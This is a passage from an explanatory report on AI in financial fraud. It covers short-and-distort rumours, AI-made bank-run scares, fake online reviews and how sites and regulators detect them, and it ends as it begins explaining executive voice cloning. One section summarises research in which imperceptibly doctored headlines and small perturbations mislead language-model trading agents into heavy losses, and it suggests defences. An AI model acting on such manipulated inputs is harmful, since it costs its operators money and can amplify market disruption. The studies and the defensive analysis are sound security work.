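This is weaker evidence than it looks. Cases against short sellers were rare before AI, and they take years. The SEC charged James Craig almost three years after his tweets, and Andrew Left was convicted seven and a half years after his Nvidia trade. A scheme from 2025 could easily still be under investigation. As in Woolcott's case, a prosecutor may also not need to establish what wrote the false statement. A Swedish appeal court recently classed the hyping of shares on X as gross market manipulation, according to Colliander, and that finding would hardly have depended on whether a person or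 a model wrote the posts.

Another, simpler explanation is that manipulators like Craig have little to gain from better text. Generative AI would help more with a long, technical accusation, such as one built on forged financial accounts or a file from an invented whistleblower, so a first case seems most likely to be of that kind.

### Rumours about banks

A bank is an unusually good target for a short-and-distort because a false story about it can become partly true. If enough depositors believe the bank is failing and withdraw their money, it may have to sell assets at a loss and then fail.

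In February 2025 two British organisations that work on disinformation, Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, published a study of how AI might start a bank run. They used AI to produce false headlines and memes suggesting that customers' money was not safe, showed samples to about 500 people in Britain and asked whether they would move their money. A third said they were extremely likely to, and another 27% somewhat likely. The researchers used average deposits and the price and reach of social media advertisements to estimate that every £10 spent on spreading the material could shift as much as £1 million.

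That estimate looks far too high. If £10 buys 2,000 views of an advertisement and a typical customer holds £5,000, then 200 viewers, or one in ten, would have to empty their accounts to move £1 million. Advertisers are usually content if one viewer in a hundred clicks. The estimate holds only if people scrolling past an advertisement behave as the survey respondents said they would after being shown the material and asked about it.

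People often don't do what they say they will. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in what they did. Moving a bank account also takes effort, because the customer has to open another one and redirect a salary and bills. At the time of the survey, Britain's deposit guarantee covered £85,000 per person at each bank (it is now £120,000), so most customers had no financial reason to move their money. Both organisations behind the survey work on countering the threat, so they have a stake in how serious it appears. The survey does show that many people found the fakes alarming.

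False rumours can alarm a bank's customers without the help of AI. In May 2019, false WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to collapse, and customers queued at branches in west London to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The rumour was easier to believe because the bank had disclosed a serious accounting error a few months earlier. The bank survived.

The usual example of a bank run at internet speed is Silicon Valley Bank, in California. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (2023), Cookson, Fox and colleagues found that banks already discussed heavily on Twitter lost more of their stock market value during the crisis. The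 effect was stronger at banks with large unrealised losses and many uninsured deposits. Bank shares fell immediately after negative tweets, particularly tweets by members of the start-up community, who were likely to be depositors.

The tweets spread news of a real loss. More than nine-tenths of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers were right to worry. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used data on payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. They concluded that large institutional depositors, not small savers, had driven the runs. This counts against the British scenario, in which cheap advertisements frighten ordinary customers. A forger would do better to target a few dozen corporate treasurers, who are harder to fool but have far more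 to lose by waiting.

### Programs that read the news

Treasurers and fund managers can phone someone to check a story before they act, but programs that trade on headlines usually don't check. Several research teams have tested whether false or doctored news can mislead the language models in these programs.

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a simulated trading system that combined price forecasts with a language model's reading of the day's headlines. They altered headlines in ways a human reader would not notice, which changed the company the model linked to the news or whether it classified the news as good or bad. Tampering on a single day in a 14-month simulation cut the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. *TradeTrap* (2025) used historical US share prices to test trading agents, which are programs that use a language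 model to plan and place their own trades. Small disturbances to one part of an agent, including the market information it received, could lead it to put nearly all its money into a few stocks and lose heavily.

These experiments measure how much the deceived trader loses, not how much a manipulator would gain. The simulations replay past prices, so the program's mistaken orders cannot move the market. Whether they would in reality depends on how many firms run similar models on the same news feed. If many do, one doctored headline could set off a wave of selling without any human believing it, much as the Associated Press tweet did with the simpler programs of 2013. A firm can reduce the risk cheaply by stripping irregular characters and hidden text from headlines before the model reads them, and by requiring a second source before the program trades.

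That would not stop lies written in ordinary text, which are an older problem. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (Clarke, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied articles on Seeking Alpha that the SEC had identified as fake, all from before ChatGPT. Readers who left comments showed no ability to spot the fakes, and the site's editors showed only a modest ability. Share prices reacted less to the fake articles than to genuine ones, so some traders were discounting them. Software could identify the fakes from their language, but it was trained on human writing and may do worse on articles written by a model.

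## How are fake reviews produced in bulk, and what has AI changed?

A false story about a share earns nothing unless its author has already bet on the price. A seller who wants a better star rating can simply buy one, a review at a time, and could do so long before ChatGPT. The trade runs largely through private groups on social media, where brokers match paying businesses with people willing to post, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

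### Buyers, brokers and accounts

On Amazon, fake reviews come mainly from recruited shoppers. A seller or broker advertises a product in a private group, a member buys it on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. In 2020, about 23 such groups were active on Facebook on an average day, with some 16,000 members each and more than 500 new requests per group. About 15% of the products also carried a commission, averaging roughly $6. Because the member paid for the product, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase".

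Most of the cost of a fake review is the product, which the seller refunds. Suppose an item sells for $33, Amazon keeps $5, and making and delivering it costs $12. The seller earns $16 on the sale and then refunds $33, so each review costs $17 and a hundred cost $1,700, before commissions. The cost rises with the product's price, which probably explains why the main buyers of fake reviews sell goods at around $15 to $40 (Zhai and Ching, 2026, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*). Products in these groups typically rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. After the sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews grew by about 70%, presumably because many real customers had expected something better.

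Google Maps does not ask for proof of purchase, so a supplier needs only accounts to post fake reviews there. Some operators run an account farm, a stock of accounts under one person's control. A man selling Google Maps reviews from a Pakistani phone number quoted $100 for 20, according to The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report. Other suppliers recruit strangers, some of whom are cheated themselves. Google warns users about messages offering money to rate places they have never visited, and says the sender may later demand payment in exchange for more work.

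### What a language model replaces

Without a language model, an account farm has to pay writers or reuse text, and reused text exposes the farm. A model removes most of that trade-off. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, used six models to write 78,724 reviews of businesses in many tones for research on detection. Generating a review of that length costs a fraction of a cent. The saving is small compared with the $5 and $17 above for anyone already paying for accounts or refunds, and smallest on Amazon, where recruited shoppers used to write the reviews themselves.

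Careless use of a model also produces reviews that follow a new kind of template. Yang (2025), whose work Schäfer and colleagues summarise, examined more than 6,000 Amazon reviews and found that the AI-written ones tended to echo the product description instead of describing what the product was like to use. The advertising verification company DoubleVerify found app reviews that still contained a chatbot's stock apology identifying itself as an AI language model.

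A model can help an account look established, though it can't buy the product or pass a phone check. Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-written posts on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn its "Elite" badge by publishing enough reviews. Kay Dean, a former federal criminal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, says fraudsters want the badge because it makes their profiles more convincing.

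The clearest link between a particular AI tool and fake reviews comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, filed in September 2024 against the company behind the writing tool Rytr. According to ABC News, the agency alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds, and possibly thousands, of reviews for businesses that included garage-door repairers and sellers of "replica" designer handbags. The company settled, but in December 2025 the FTC set the settlement order aside because it concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements. The case therefore never established how many of those reviews reached a review site or how many were false.

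### How many reviews does AI write?

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 Amazon best-sellers in ten categories through Pangram's detector. It classed 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-written with high confidence. Of those, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human-written reviews. In an opinion piece for TechRadar, Spero put the AI-written share at 5.2% for baby products and 1.7% for garden products. The piece gives slightly different figures for human-written reviews, 56% five-star and 21% one-star, without explaining the change.

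Pangram sells the detector that produced these numbers, so it gains customers when review sites and shoppers worry about AI text. Nobody outside the company has checked the 909 reviews, and no one could check them fully, because only the reviewers know how they wrote them. Even a low error rate matters when the thing being counted is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one human review in a thousand, about 30 of the 909 would be mistakes. At one in a hundred, nearly 300 would be. Originality.ai also sells a detector but reached a different answer. Its study *31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals* (2024) put the share of "likely fake" holiday reviews at ten times Pangram's figure.

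Even if the detector made no mistakes, 3% would be the share of reviews generated by AI, not the share that are fake. Spero acknowledges that some of the reviewers may be customers who lacked the time or the words to write a review themselves. The FTC's 2024 rule, as the law firm Mintz (2024) summarises it, prohibits reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience or identity. An honest customer who asks a chatbot for help misrepresents neither, so Spero goes too far when he calls AI-generated reviews illegal. Amazon and Trustpilot told ABC News that they allow AI help if the experience is genuine, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text.

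Spero emphasizes that 93% of the AI-written reviews were verified purchases, but he does not give the percentage for human reviews, so the figure can't show that the two differ. It is equally consistent with the refund trade, in which the reviewer buys the product, and with ordinary customers using ChatGPT. The front page is also an unusual sample. Spero told ABC News that AI-written reviews rose to the top of Amazon's results because they were detailed and looked well thought out, so the share of AI-written reviews further down may be lower.

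The Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of local home, legal and medical services. According to its announcement, *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* (2024), the company judged nearly 14% of them, about 10 million, likely fake. It also said with "high confidence" that AI had written 2.3 million of the 73 million wholly or partly. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, people wrote more than three-quarters of the suspected fakes without AI.

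The 2.3 million are also about 3% of the sample, but the match with Pangram's figure is probably a coincidence, since the two companies used different methods on different sites. The Transparency Company looked only at Google Maps and used more than 170 signals, according to The Tynan Files. Its founder, Curtis Boyd, has been getting fake reviews taken down since 2019, so he too has a business reason to find many. *$300 Billion Lost to Fake Reviews* (Hartzer, 2024) repeats the report's claim that AI-written reviews were growing by 80% a month. At that rate the number would grow more than a thousandfold in a year, so the growth can only have been a brief spurt from a very low base.

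The claims about app stores are more striking, but the numbers are less usable. DoubleVerify's *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025) reports that the company found more than three times as many apps with AI-written fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Its researchers told Lazzaro (2024), in *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps*, that tens of thousands of such reviews were supporting thousands of malicious apps. Some app makers generated the reviews themselves, and others hired gig workers. The reviews persuade people to install an app that runs advertisements in the background, sometimes while the device appears to be off, and the maker bills advertisers for them.

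DoubleVerify sells protection against this fraud and doesn't say how many apps it examined in either year, so the threefold rise could partly reflect a more thorough search. Its most detailed example is a streaming app. It judged half the app's reviews fake because supposedly different users wrote in the same style, capitalised every word and gave five stars even with comments such as "not quite there yet". Those signs suggest that one operator ran many accounts, but they don't establish that the operator used a model.

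Some academic researchers have tried to avoid judging individual texts. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews from around the dates when language models became sharply cheaper or more capable. They compared verified reviews with non-verified ones, which are presumably easier to fabricate and so should react more if AI is being used to write fakes. They found short, concentrated bursts of activity after the changes. None of the three sells a detector, and their method can't mistake a stiff human style for a machine's. But it can't identify individual fake reviews, and honest customers get access to the same models at the same time, so they could account for some of the activity.

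### Praise, attacks and extortion

Most of the AI-written reviews that Pangram and DoubleVerify found are positive. This may be partly because angry customers rarely need a chatbot's help to write a review. A seller who buys praise also keeps the whole benefit, whereas a seller who hurts one of thirty rivals with fake bad reviews shares the lost customers with the other twenty-nine. Zhai and Ching cite earlier research that found very few fake negative reviews of competitors on Amazon, and they attribute this to the cost of fake reviews and the number of sellers. A company that blames a wave of bad reviews on a rival using a chatbot therefore needs separate evidence, such as shared accounts, timing or messages.

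Extortion changes the economics of fake reviews because the victim pays the attacker directly. In June 2025 Natalia Piper, a building contractor in Los Angeles, received a WhatsApp message from a Pakistani number saying that someone had ordered 20 negative reviews of her business. She had already paid $150 to a person with a Bangladeshi number to remove bad reviews, and she now paid another $100. A few weeks later, ten more negative reviews appeared. She refused to pay again, and Google eventually removed them, but by then her rating had fallen from 5.0 to 3.6.

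Small firms are vulnerable because they have few reviews to dilute the fakes. If a rating is a simple average, 20 one-star reviews have these effects on a business with a perfect score:

| Five-star reviews beforehand | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 37 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 |

Dean identified more than 150 businesses around the world that had received such reviews. One account that attacked Piper's firm had also posted against more than 30 others, including a locksmith in Switzerland and a drywall company in Washington state. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a scammer who calls himself "Dr. Shaan" and on a financial services worker in California whose attackers named her and described incidents with customers they had invented.

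The scammers often claim that a competitor hired them, according to Near Media's *Review Extortion*. The man who quoted $100 for 20 reviews told the New York Times that he had real clients and was only giving businesses the chance to pay instead. He offered no proof, and the claim is useful to him whether or not it is true. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google opened a form for reporting these threats in November 2025, and its account of the scheme mentions fake one-star reviews followed by a demand for payment, but no competitor.

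It is unknown whether AI wrote the reviews in any of these attacks. The New York Times says AI has helped fake reviewers in general, but it presents no evidence that a model wrote the reviews it describes. Nick Betourney, who runs a moving company in Georgia, was struck by their detail. One claimed that his movers had deliberately smashed a customer's box on the ground, which either a person or a model could have written quickly. Near Media's count of complaints in Google's business forum was steady for about two years, then rose sharply from March 2025. Cheap AI text had been available for most of that time, so it doesn't obviously explain the jump.

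### Can readers tell?

People probably can't tell AI-written reviews from real ones by the text alone. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products, along with the product information. The researchers took 25 reviews at random from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write the rest, instructing it to imitate ordinary customers. Participants judged whether each review was real or fake and were right 50.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

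Participants judged 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the fake ones to be real, so they mostly trusted what they read, whether or not a person had written it. Their average confidence was 67, apparently on a 100-point scale, but more confident participants were no more accurate, and neither were those more familiar with language models. Seven leading models from early 2025 scored between 36% and 50% on the same task, mainly because they also called most reviews real. Newer models may do better.

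Participants tended to distrust praise. The higher a review's rating, the more readily they spotted a fake, but the more often they also wrongly rejected a genuine review. They were more likely to miss fake complaints. If this holds outside the experiment, readers would be most likely to believe these, which are also the attacks for which there is least evidence of AI use.

The test used only 50 reviews, from one product category and one model. It also left out information a careful shopper would check, such as the reviewer's other posts. The "real" reviews were a sample from Amazon, so a few may have been paid for, and some answers marked wrong would then be correct. ABC News cites similar findings by Balázs Kovács, a professor at Yale, so the basic result doesn't depend on this experiment alone.

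### When software summarises the reviews

Many shoppers no longer read individual reviews, because Amazon and other sites put an AI-written summary above them. Zhai and Ching argue that the way these summaries are made favours fake reviews. Amazon's software extracts the keywords that many reviews share, judges whether the reviews that mention each keyword are positive about it, and has a language model write a paragraph from the results. Reviews that mention none of the keywords are left out. Paid reviewers who barely used a product tend to list its general merits, so their reviews share keywords, while real customers write about specific experiences, such as a lid that cracked or a gift that arrived late.

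In a set of older Amazon reviews that other researchers had classed as fake or authentic, the fakes were longer (61 words on average against 45), more positive and more alike. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews by theme, 50% of the fakes fell into a shared theme, against 42% of the authentic ones, a modest gap. For a product with 800 authentic reviews averaging four stars and 200 fake five-star reviews, the plain average is 4.20. If the software counts only the 42% of authentic reviews and 50% of fakes that fall into a shared theme, the average becomes 4.23.

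Their measurements on 16,921 products in September 2025 were similar in size. Products with suspicious reviews had summaries about a tenth of a star more positive than those of other products on the same page of search results, after adjusting for star ratings. The differences in sales were larger. After Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of products with suspicious reviews improved by about 20% relative to others, and those of products Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, worsened by about 10%.

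Zhai and Ching could not observe which current reviews were fake, so they used rough proxies. They took the suspicious products from RateBud, a commercial site that grades the credibility of reviews, but about 70% of those products had a C, which RateBud defines as "good". RateBud also considers review text in its grades, so the results may partly reflect similarity that it had already penalised. The comparison with Amazon's own products is more convincing, because the difference in summaries vanished among items costing more than $100, where refunding reviewers is expensive. A change of a fifth in sales rank is large for a difference of a tenth of a star in tone, and something else that changed after August 2023 may account for part of it.

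The older fake reviews in their data came mostly from human reviewers whom other researchers had identified several years earlier. A seller who has a model write 200 reviews from one product description would probably get the same merits repeated in each, and that repetition makes those merits more likely to appear in the summaries. More varied instructions would make the reviews harder to recognise as a group, but would also reduce their influence on the summary.

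## How do review sites find and remove fakes?

Shoppers who doubt a review have little to judge it by except its text, and people are about as accurate as a coin toss at spotting fakes that way. The site that hosts the review knows much more, including whether the reviewer bought the product, when they opened the account, which device they used and what else they have rated. Software checks most reviews against such records before they appear, and staff look at the doubtful ones. In 2024, Tripadvisor's software passed 87.8% of reviews, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to moderators (Tripadvisor, 2025). Amazon blocks a review when it is confident that the review is fake, and may also ban the account or sue the people behind it.

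### The signals, from purchases to text

The simplest check is whether purchase records show that the account bought the product. This makes fake reviews more expensive, but it doesn't stop sellers from refunding real purchases in exchange for reviews. Google Maps usually has no purchase records for the services its users review, such as haircuts and plumbing.

Account age and history are another signal. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an undercover investigation for the British consumer group Which? that seems to date from 2022, found a business with a near-perfect Trustpilot score based on 974 reviews. People who had reviewed nothing else left 91% of its five-star ratings. But a new account is weak evidence by itself. More than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases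 scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) puts that year's total at 70 million reviews, so about a third came from first-time reviewers.

Sites also watch for bursts of reviews. If a moving company normally gets two reviews a week and they arrive at random, the chance of ten on a given day is less than one in a trillion. According to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), Google responds to a spike by deleting the spam, pausing new reviews, alerting the owner and telling visitors why reviews have stopped. This would have helped Natalia Piper, the contractor whom extortionists targeted, though a pause also blocks reviews from real customers.

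Honest people also cause bursts of reviews. In 2025, Yelp put more than 1,450 alerts on American business pages after public attention brought a rush of reviews, and it removed over 80,000 of those reviews. Three-quarters of the incidents followed viral posts on social media. Many of the reviewers were probably real people who were angry, but Yelp accepts only reviews based on first-hand experience, so it doesn't have to decide whether anyone organised the reviewers.

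Shared devices can connect accounts that look unrelated. In *Millions of fake reviews blocked*, Fingerprint describes a system it sells, used at Trustpilot, that recognises a device even after its user changes the browser settings or the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A shared connection can be innocent, as when hotel guests all post from the hotel's wifi. Fingerprint also says that repetitive language had become a less reliable sign of a fake, which is consistent with account farms using language models to vary their wording. Payments are harder for a site to follow because refunds to Amazon reviewers usually go through PayPal. Amazon uses subpoenas to trace the sellers and payment services behind a broker.

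The most convincing evidence of fake reviews is often a network of accounts that have reviewed the same businesses. If two strangers each rate 20 businesses at random on a site that lists a million, they will have on average 20 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004 businesses in common. Real people overlap more because they live in the same towns, but location doesn't explain the overlap among a broker's accounts. Walsh set up a fake firm, Gold Lion Labs, and bought reviews for it. She linked 168 other businesses to the same 19 Facebook profiles. All of the firm's reviewers had also given five stars to a Mexican restaurant in Oregon.

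Walsh reported 29 profiles to Facebook, which at first took down only 18 and, under pressure from Which?, removed the rest more than a month later. Gold Lion Labs also collected 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot within three weeks, although two of its reviewers had posted the same French text saying that the company and its reviews were fake. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, blames the persistence of the trade partly on brokers' sophisticated methods of evading detection, but the two French reviews used no such method.

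### How a text detector learns

A text detector is a model trained on labeled examples to tell human writing from AI writing. Schäfer and colleagues built one from their AI-written reviews and a large set of Google reviews from before 2018, when hardly anyone had software that could write a review. They started with RoBERTa, an older language model suited to classifying text, and used 70% of the reviews to train it, 15% to choose the best version, and 15% for the final test.

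They scored the detector with F1, a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written, with recall, the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also tested it on texts unlike its training material, including parts of RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine-made writing.

| Texts in the test | F1 score |
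|---|---|
| Google reviews of the kind used in training | 99.98% |
| Short health-app reviews, with three unfamiliar models | 99.59% |
| Short Google reviews, with the same three models | 99.37% |
| RAID film reviews | 40.58% |
| RAID news articles | 35.55% |
| RAID Reddit posts | 30.39% |

A detector learns any differences between the human and AI-written text it is trained on, including some that may have nothing to do with AI. In this case, the AI-written reviews had a wider vocabulary and more punctuation. The human reviews were all several years old and came from people who had posted at least ten reviews. The AI-written reviews all came from the same 50 prompts, and the researchers suspect that the detector partly learned to recognize traces of those prompts.

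This explains why a detector can fail on new models, and why this one seemed to handle them. The three unfamiliar models, Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4, were given the same prompts as the models used in training, so their reviews probably shared the same traces. RAID was a harder test. Among its film reviews, the detector recognised every text by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but only about one in twenty by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It did almost as badly on a Mistral model, although another Mistral model had written some of its training data. A review site can't control which models its users choose or what prompts they write.

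Short texts are harder to classify because each word adds only a little evidence. With the unfamiliar models, F1 on Google reviews fell from 99.94% for texts of 100 to 300 words to 99.37% for texts of 20 to 100 words, which means roughly ten times as many mistakes. The average review in Zhai and Ching's Amazon data falls in the shorter range, and many real reviews, at under 20 words, are too short for either test.

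Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI text. Schäfer and colleagues trained another version on news articles and tested it on Google reviews, where it labelled every text AI-written, including all the human ones. Positive reviews were the hardest for all their detectors to classify, which matters because most bought reviews are positive. The study covers only one type of detector, and commercial products with broader training may do better. The researchers' best all-round version, which they trained on all four kinds of text, scored above 95% on each.

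### Why a good detector still accuses honest people

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 reviews and AI wrote 3% of them, about the share that Pangram found on Amazon's front pages. A detector catches 95% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- AI-written and flagged: 30,000 × 0.95 = 28,500
- human-written and flagged: 970,000 × 0.01 = 9,700

The site now has 38,200 flags, and a quarter of them are false positives. The detector is no worse than it was in the laboratory, where an even mix of human and AI text would have given it an F1 of about 97%. Here its F1 on the AI-written reviews is 84%, because there are so many more human reviews to be wrong about. Its false-alarm rate matters more than the proportion it catches:

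| Human reviews wrongly flagged | Number flagged in error | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 970 | 3% |
| 1% | 9,700 | 25% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 63% |

Even the 28,500 correct flags will include honest reviews. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, told CNBC that most AI-written reviews are not fake. Tripadvisor removes them anyway, as Yelp does, because it doesn't want its reviews to sound alike. A site with that policy only has to show that a model wrote the text. Amazon and Trustpilot allow AI help, so they have to show that the experience was false, which a text detector can't do.

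If half of the AI-written reviews are honest, only 14,250 of the 38,200 flags point to a fake, or 37%. This leaves out fakes that people wrote, which the detector isn't designed to find. Suppose the site then removes a flagged review only if the account shares a device with others that rate the same businesses, and that this is true of 60% of fakes but only 0.5% of honest reviews. It would remove 8,550 fakes and about 120 honest reviews, so nearly 99% of its removals would be right. But 5,700 flagged fakes would stay up. The calculation also assumes that the two signals fail independently, which might not be true if, say, a hotel encourages its guests to write reviews with a chatbot on a lobby computer.

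### What the removal totals count

All five large sites publish totals. The table uses the latest figures from Amazon, Yelp and Tripadvisor, which reports every two years. Google's latest figures come from Samantaray, and Trustpilot's from NewsIreland.EU.

| Site | Year | Blocked or removed | Reviews received or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | No figure |
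| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 292 million that broke its policies | Over 1 billion published |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million fakes | 70 million received |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews | 31.1 million received |
| Yelp | 2025 | 11% removed by staff, another 17% not recommended | About 22 million received |

The rows count different things. Google's total covers everything that breaks its policies, which can include insults and advertisements. Yelp's software moves reviews it does not recommend off the main page and leaves them out of the star rating. It often does this because they seem unreliable or lack detail, so their total is not a count of fakes either. Yelp also closed over 1.3 million accounts, 138% more than in 2024, but most of the closures involved fake airline phone-support lines.

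Amazon says it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. Its figures have since become vaguer, and "hundreds of millions" could mean a rise or a fall.

Even an exact count of removals wouldn't show how many fakes remain. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews and kept 62.2 million. If it removed only fakes and caught 90% of them, about 870,000 got through, or 1.4% of the remaining reviews. If it caught half, 7.8 million got through, or 12.5%. Trustpilot says automated systems made 91% of the removals, but that figure doesn't measure the share of fakes it caught. The rise from 4.5 million removals in 2024 could mean more fakes, better software or stricter rules.

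Estimating how many fakes remain would require checking a random sample of published reviews against purchase and device records, which only the sites hold. Outsiders can count the reviews that disappear after publication. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports such a count, based on 2.7 million posts. The count misses everything Google blocks before publication, and nobody outside Google can say how many of the deleted reviews were honest.

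The totals for AI-written reviews are also hard to compare. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews in 2025, about 2.3% of submissions, while Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7%. The gap may reflect differences in the year, the reviewers or the detection tools.

### What the law requires of sellers and sites

The FTC's rule on reviews took effect in the United States on 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience. It also prohibits paying for praise, suppressing criticism and buying fake followers. The FTC can seek more than $53,000 for each violation. The hundred refund-trade reviews in the earlier example cost about $1,700 to buy. If a court counted each one as a violation,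 the maximum penalty would be more than $5.3 million.

For more than a year the FTC hardly used the rule. On 22 December 2025 it announced warning letters to ten companies and the setting aside of the Rytr order, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The first cases came in 2026. The makers of TruHeight, a supplement they claimed would make children taller, agreed to pay $750,000 over allegations that included reviews by their own employees, according to the FTC.

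The Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service on 11 May 2026. The FTC alleges that the company created thousands of online profiles for home-repair firms that did not exist, and used invented five-star reviews to dilute real customers' one-star reviews. The company also allegedly bought reviews and used pictures of real people to make them look genuine, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. These allegations depend on who wrote the reviews and who paid for them, so prosecutors don't need a text detector to prove them.

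The American rule is aimed at businesses that fake reviews and exempts sites that merely host them. Since April 2025, Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required any business that publishes consumer reviews, including sites that only host them, to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes and undisclosed paid reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can itself rule that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

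The CMA had been investigating Amazon and Google since 2021, and both gave it formal undertakings in 2025. Google agreed in January to improve detection, put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that boost their ratings with fakes, and bar repeat offenders from posting. Amazon agreed in June to similar measures, including sanctions for sellers who move good reviews from one product to another. Neither company admitted breaking the law. Which? wants sites to go further and share data on suspicious activity with the regulator and each other. This makes sense because the broker that Walsh used was selling reviews for three sites at once.

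Since May 2022, EU rules have prohibited traders from commissioning false reviews and from claiming that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. A trader that shows reviews must also say whether and how it checks them. The Digital Services Act gives some protection against mistaken removals, because most platforms must tell users why they removed a post and larger ones must let them appeal. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, according to Business Quarter. Trustpilot disputes the findings and says it will appeal.

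Sites also sue the brokers. Amazon took legal action against 115 of them over two years, and says that more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped trading in 2024 as a result. In the same year a Milan court ruled against an Italian broker's site. Amazon reports that its legal actions closed more than 100 websites in 2025, but that total includes sites used for other scams. Amazon doesn't say how many reopened under another name, which would be easy when much of the business runs through private groups. Yelp infiltrates such groups and made over 1,020 reports to platforms including Facebook, Instagram and Reddit in 2025. The platforms acted on 60% of the reports.

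A company that wants to sue a reviewer usually has to get the site to identify them first. In 2025, Yelp disclosed no personal information for 99% of the American accounts targeted by legal demands. Withholding this information protects honest critics from businesses that want to silence them, but it also makes rivals who write fake complaints harder to identify.

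## How do criminals use a cloned executive voice to obtain a payment?

An employee on the phone with someone who sounds like the chief executive has to decide quickly whether to make a payment, often after promising to tell nobody. Criminals were running this fraud by email and telephone long before voice cloning existed, but a cloned voice removes one of the employee's reasons for doubting the caller.

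### From a recording to a voice

A typical cloning system starts with a speaker encoder, software that turns a recording into a fixed list of numbers describing the voice, whatever the words. Engineers train it on clips of thousands of people, adjusting it until two clips of the same person give similar lists and clips of different people do not. A common measure of the similarity between two lists, a and b, is

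cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Suppose each list had only three numbers. Two clips of one executive might give (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.3), which have a similarity of 0.99. A clip of somebody else might give (0.1, 0.9, −0.4), which has a similarity of only 0.42 to the executive's first clip. A system that Ye Jia and colleagues at Google published in 2018 used 256 numbers.

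A speech generator then uses the list to turn typed text into speech in that voice. The generator has already learned from many other speakers how people pronounce words, so a short sample is enough to supply what is particular to one voice. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that its system needed a 15-second sample, according to FM magazine's *How accountants can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud*.

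The list can also control a voice converter. The criminal speaks into a microphone, and the software keeps the words and timing but changes the voice. Typed text works for a voice message, but conversion makes a conversation easier to hold.

Executives of listed companies provide voice samples as part of their job. They speak on quarterly earnings calls, and many also give interviews and speeches that stay online. In *Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (Richardson, 2026), a crisis adviser at a lawyer-run firm describes each of these appearances as potential training data for attackers. An executive who talks for 15 minutes on one call provides 60 samples of the 15-second length OpenAI needed. Because the samples can now be so short, the heads of small private firms are exposed too.

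### From the first message to the transfer

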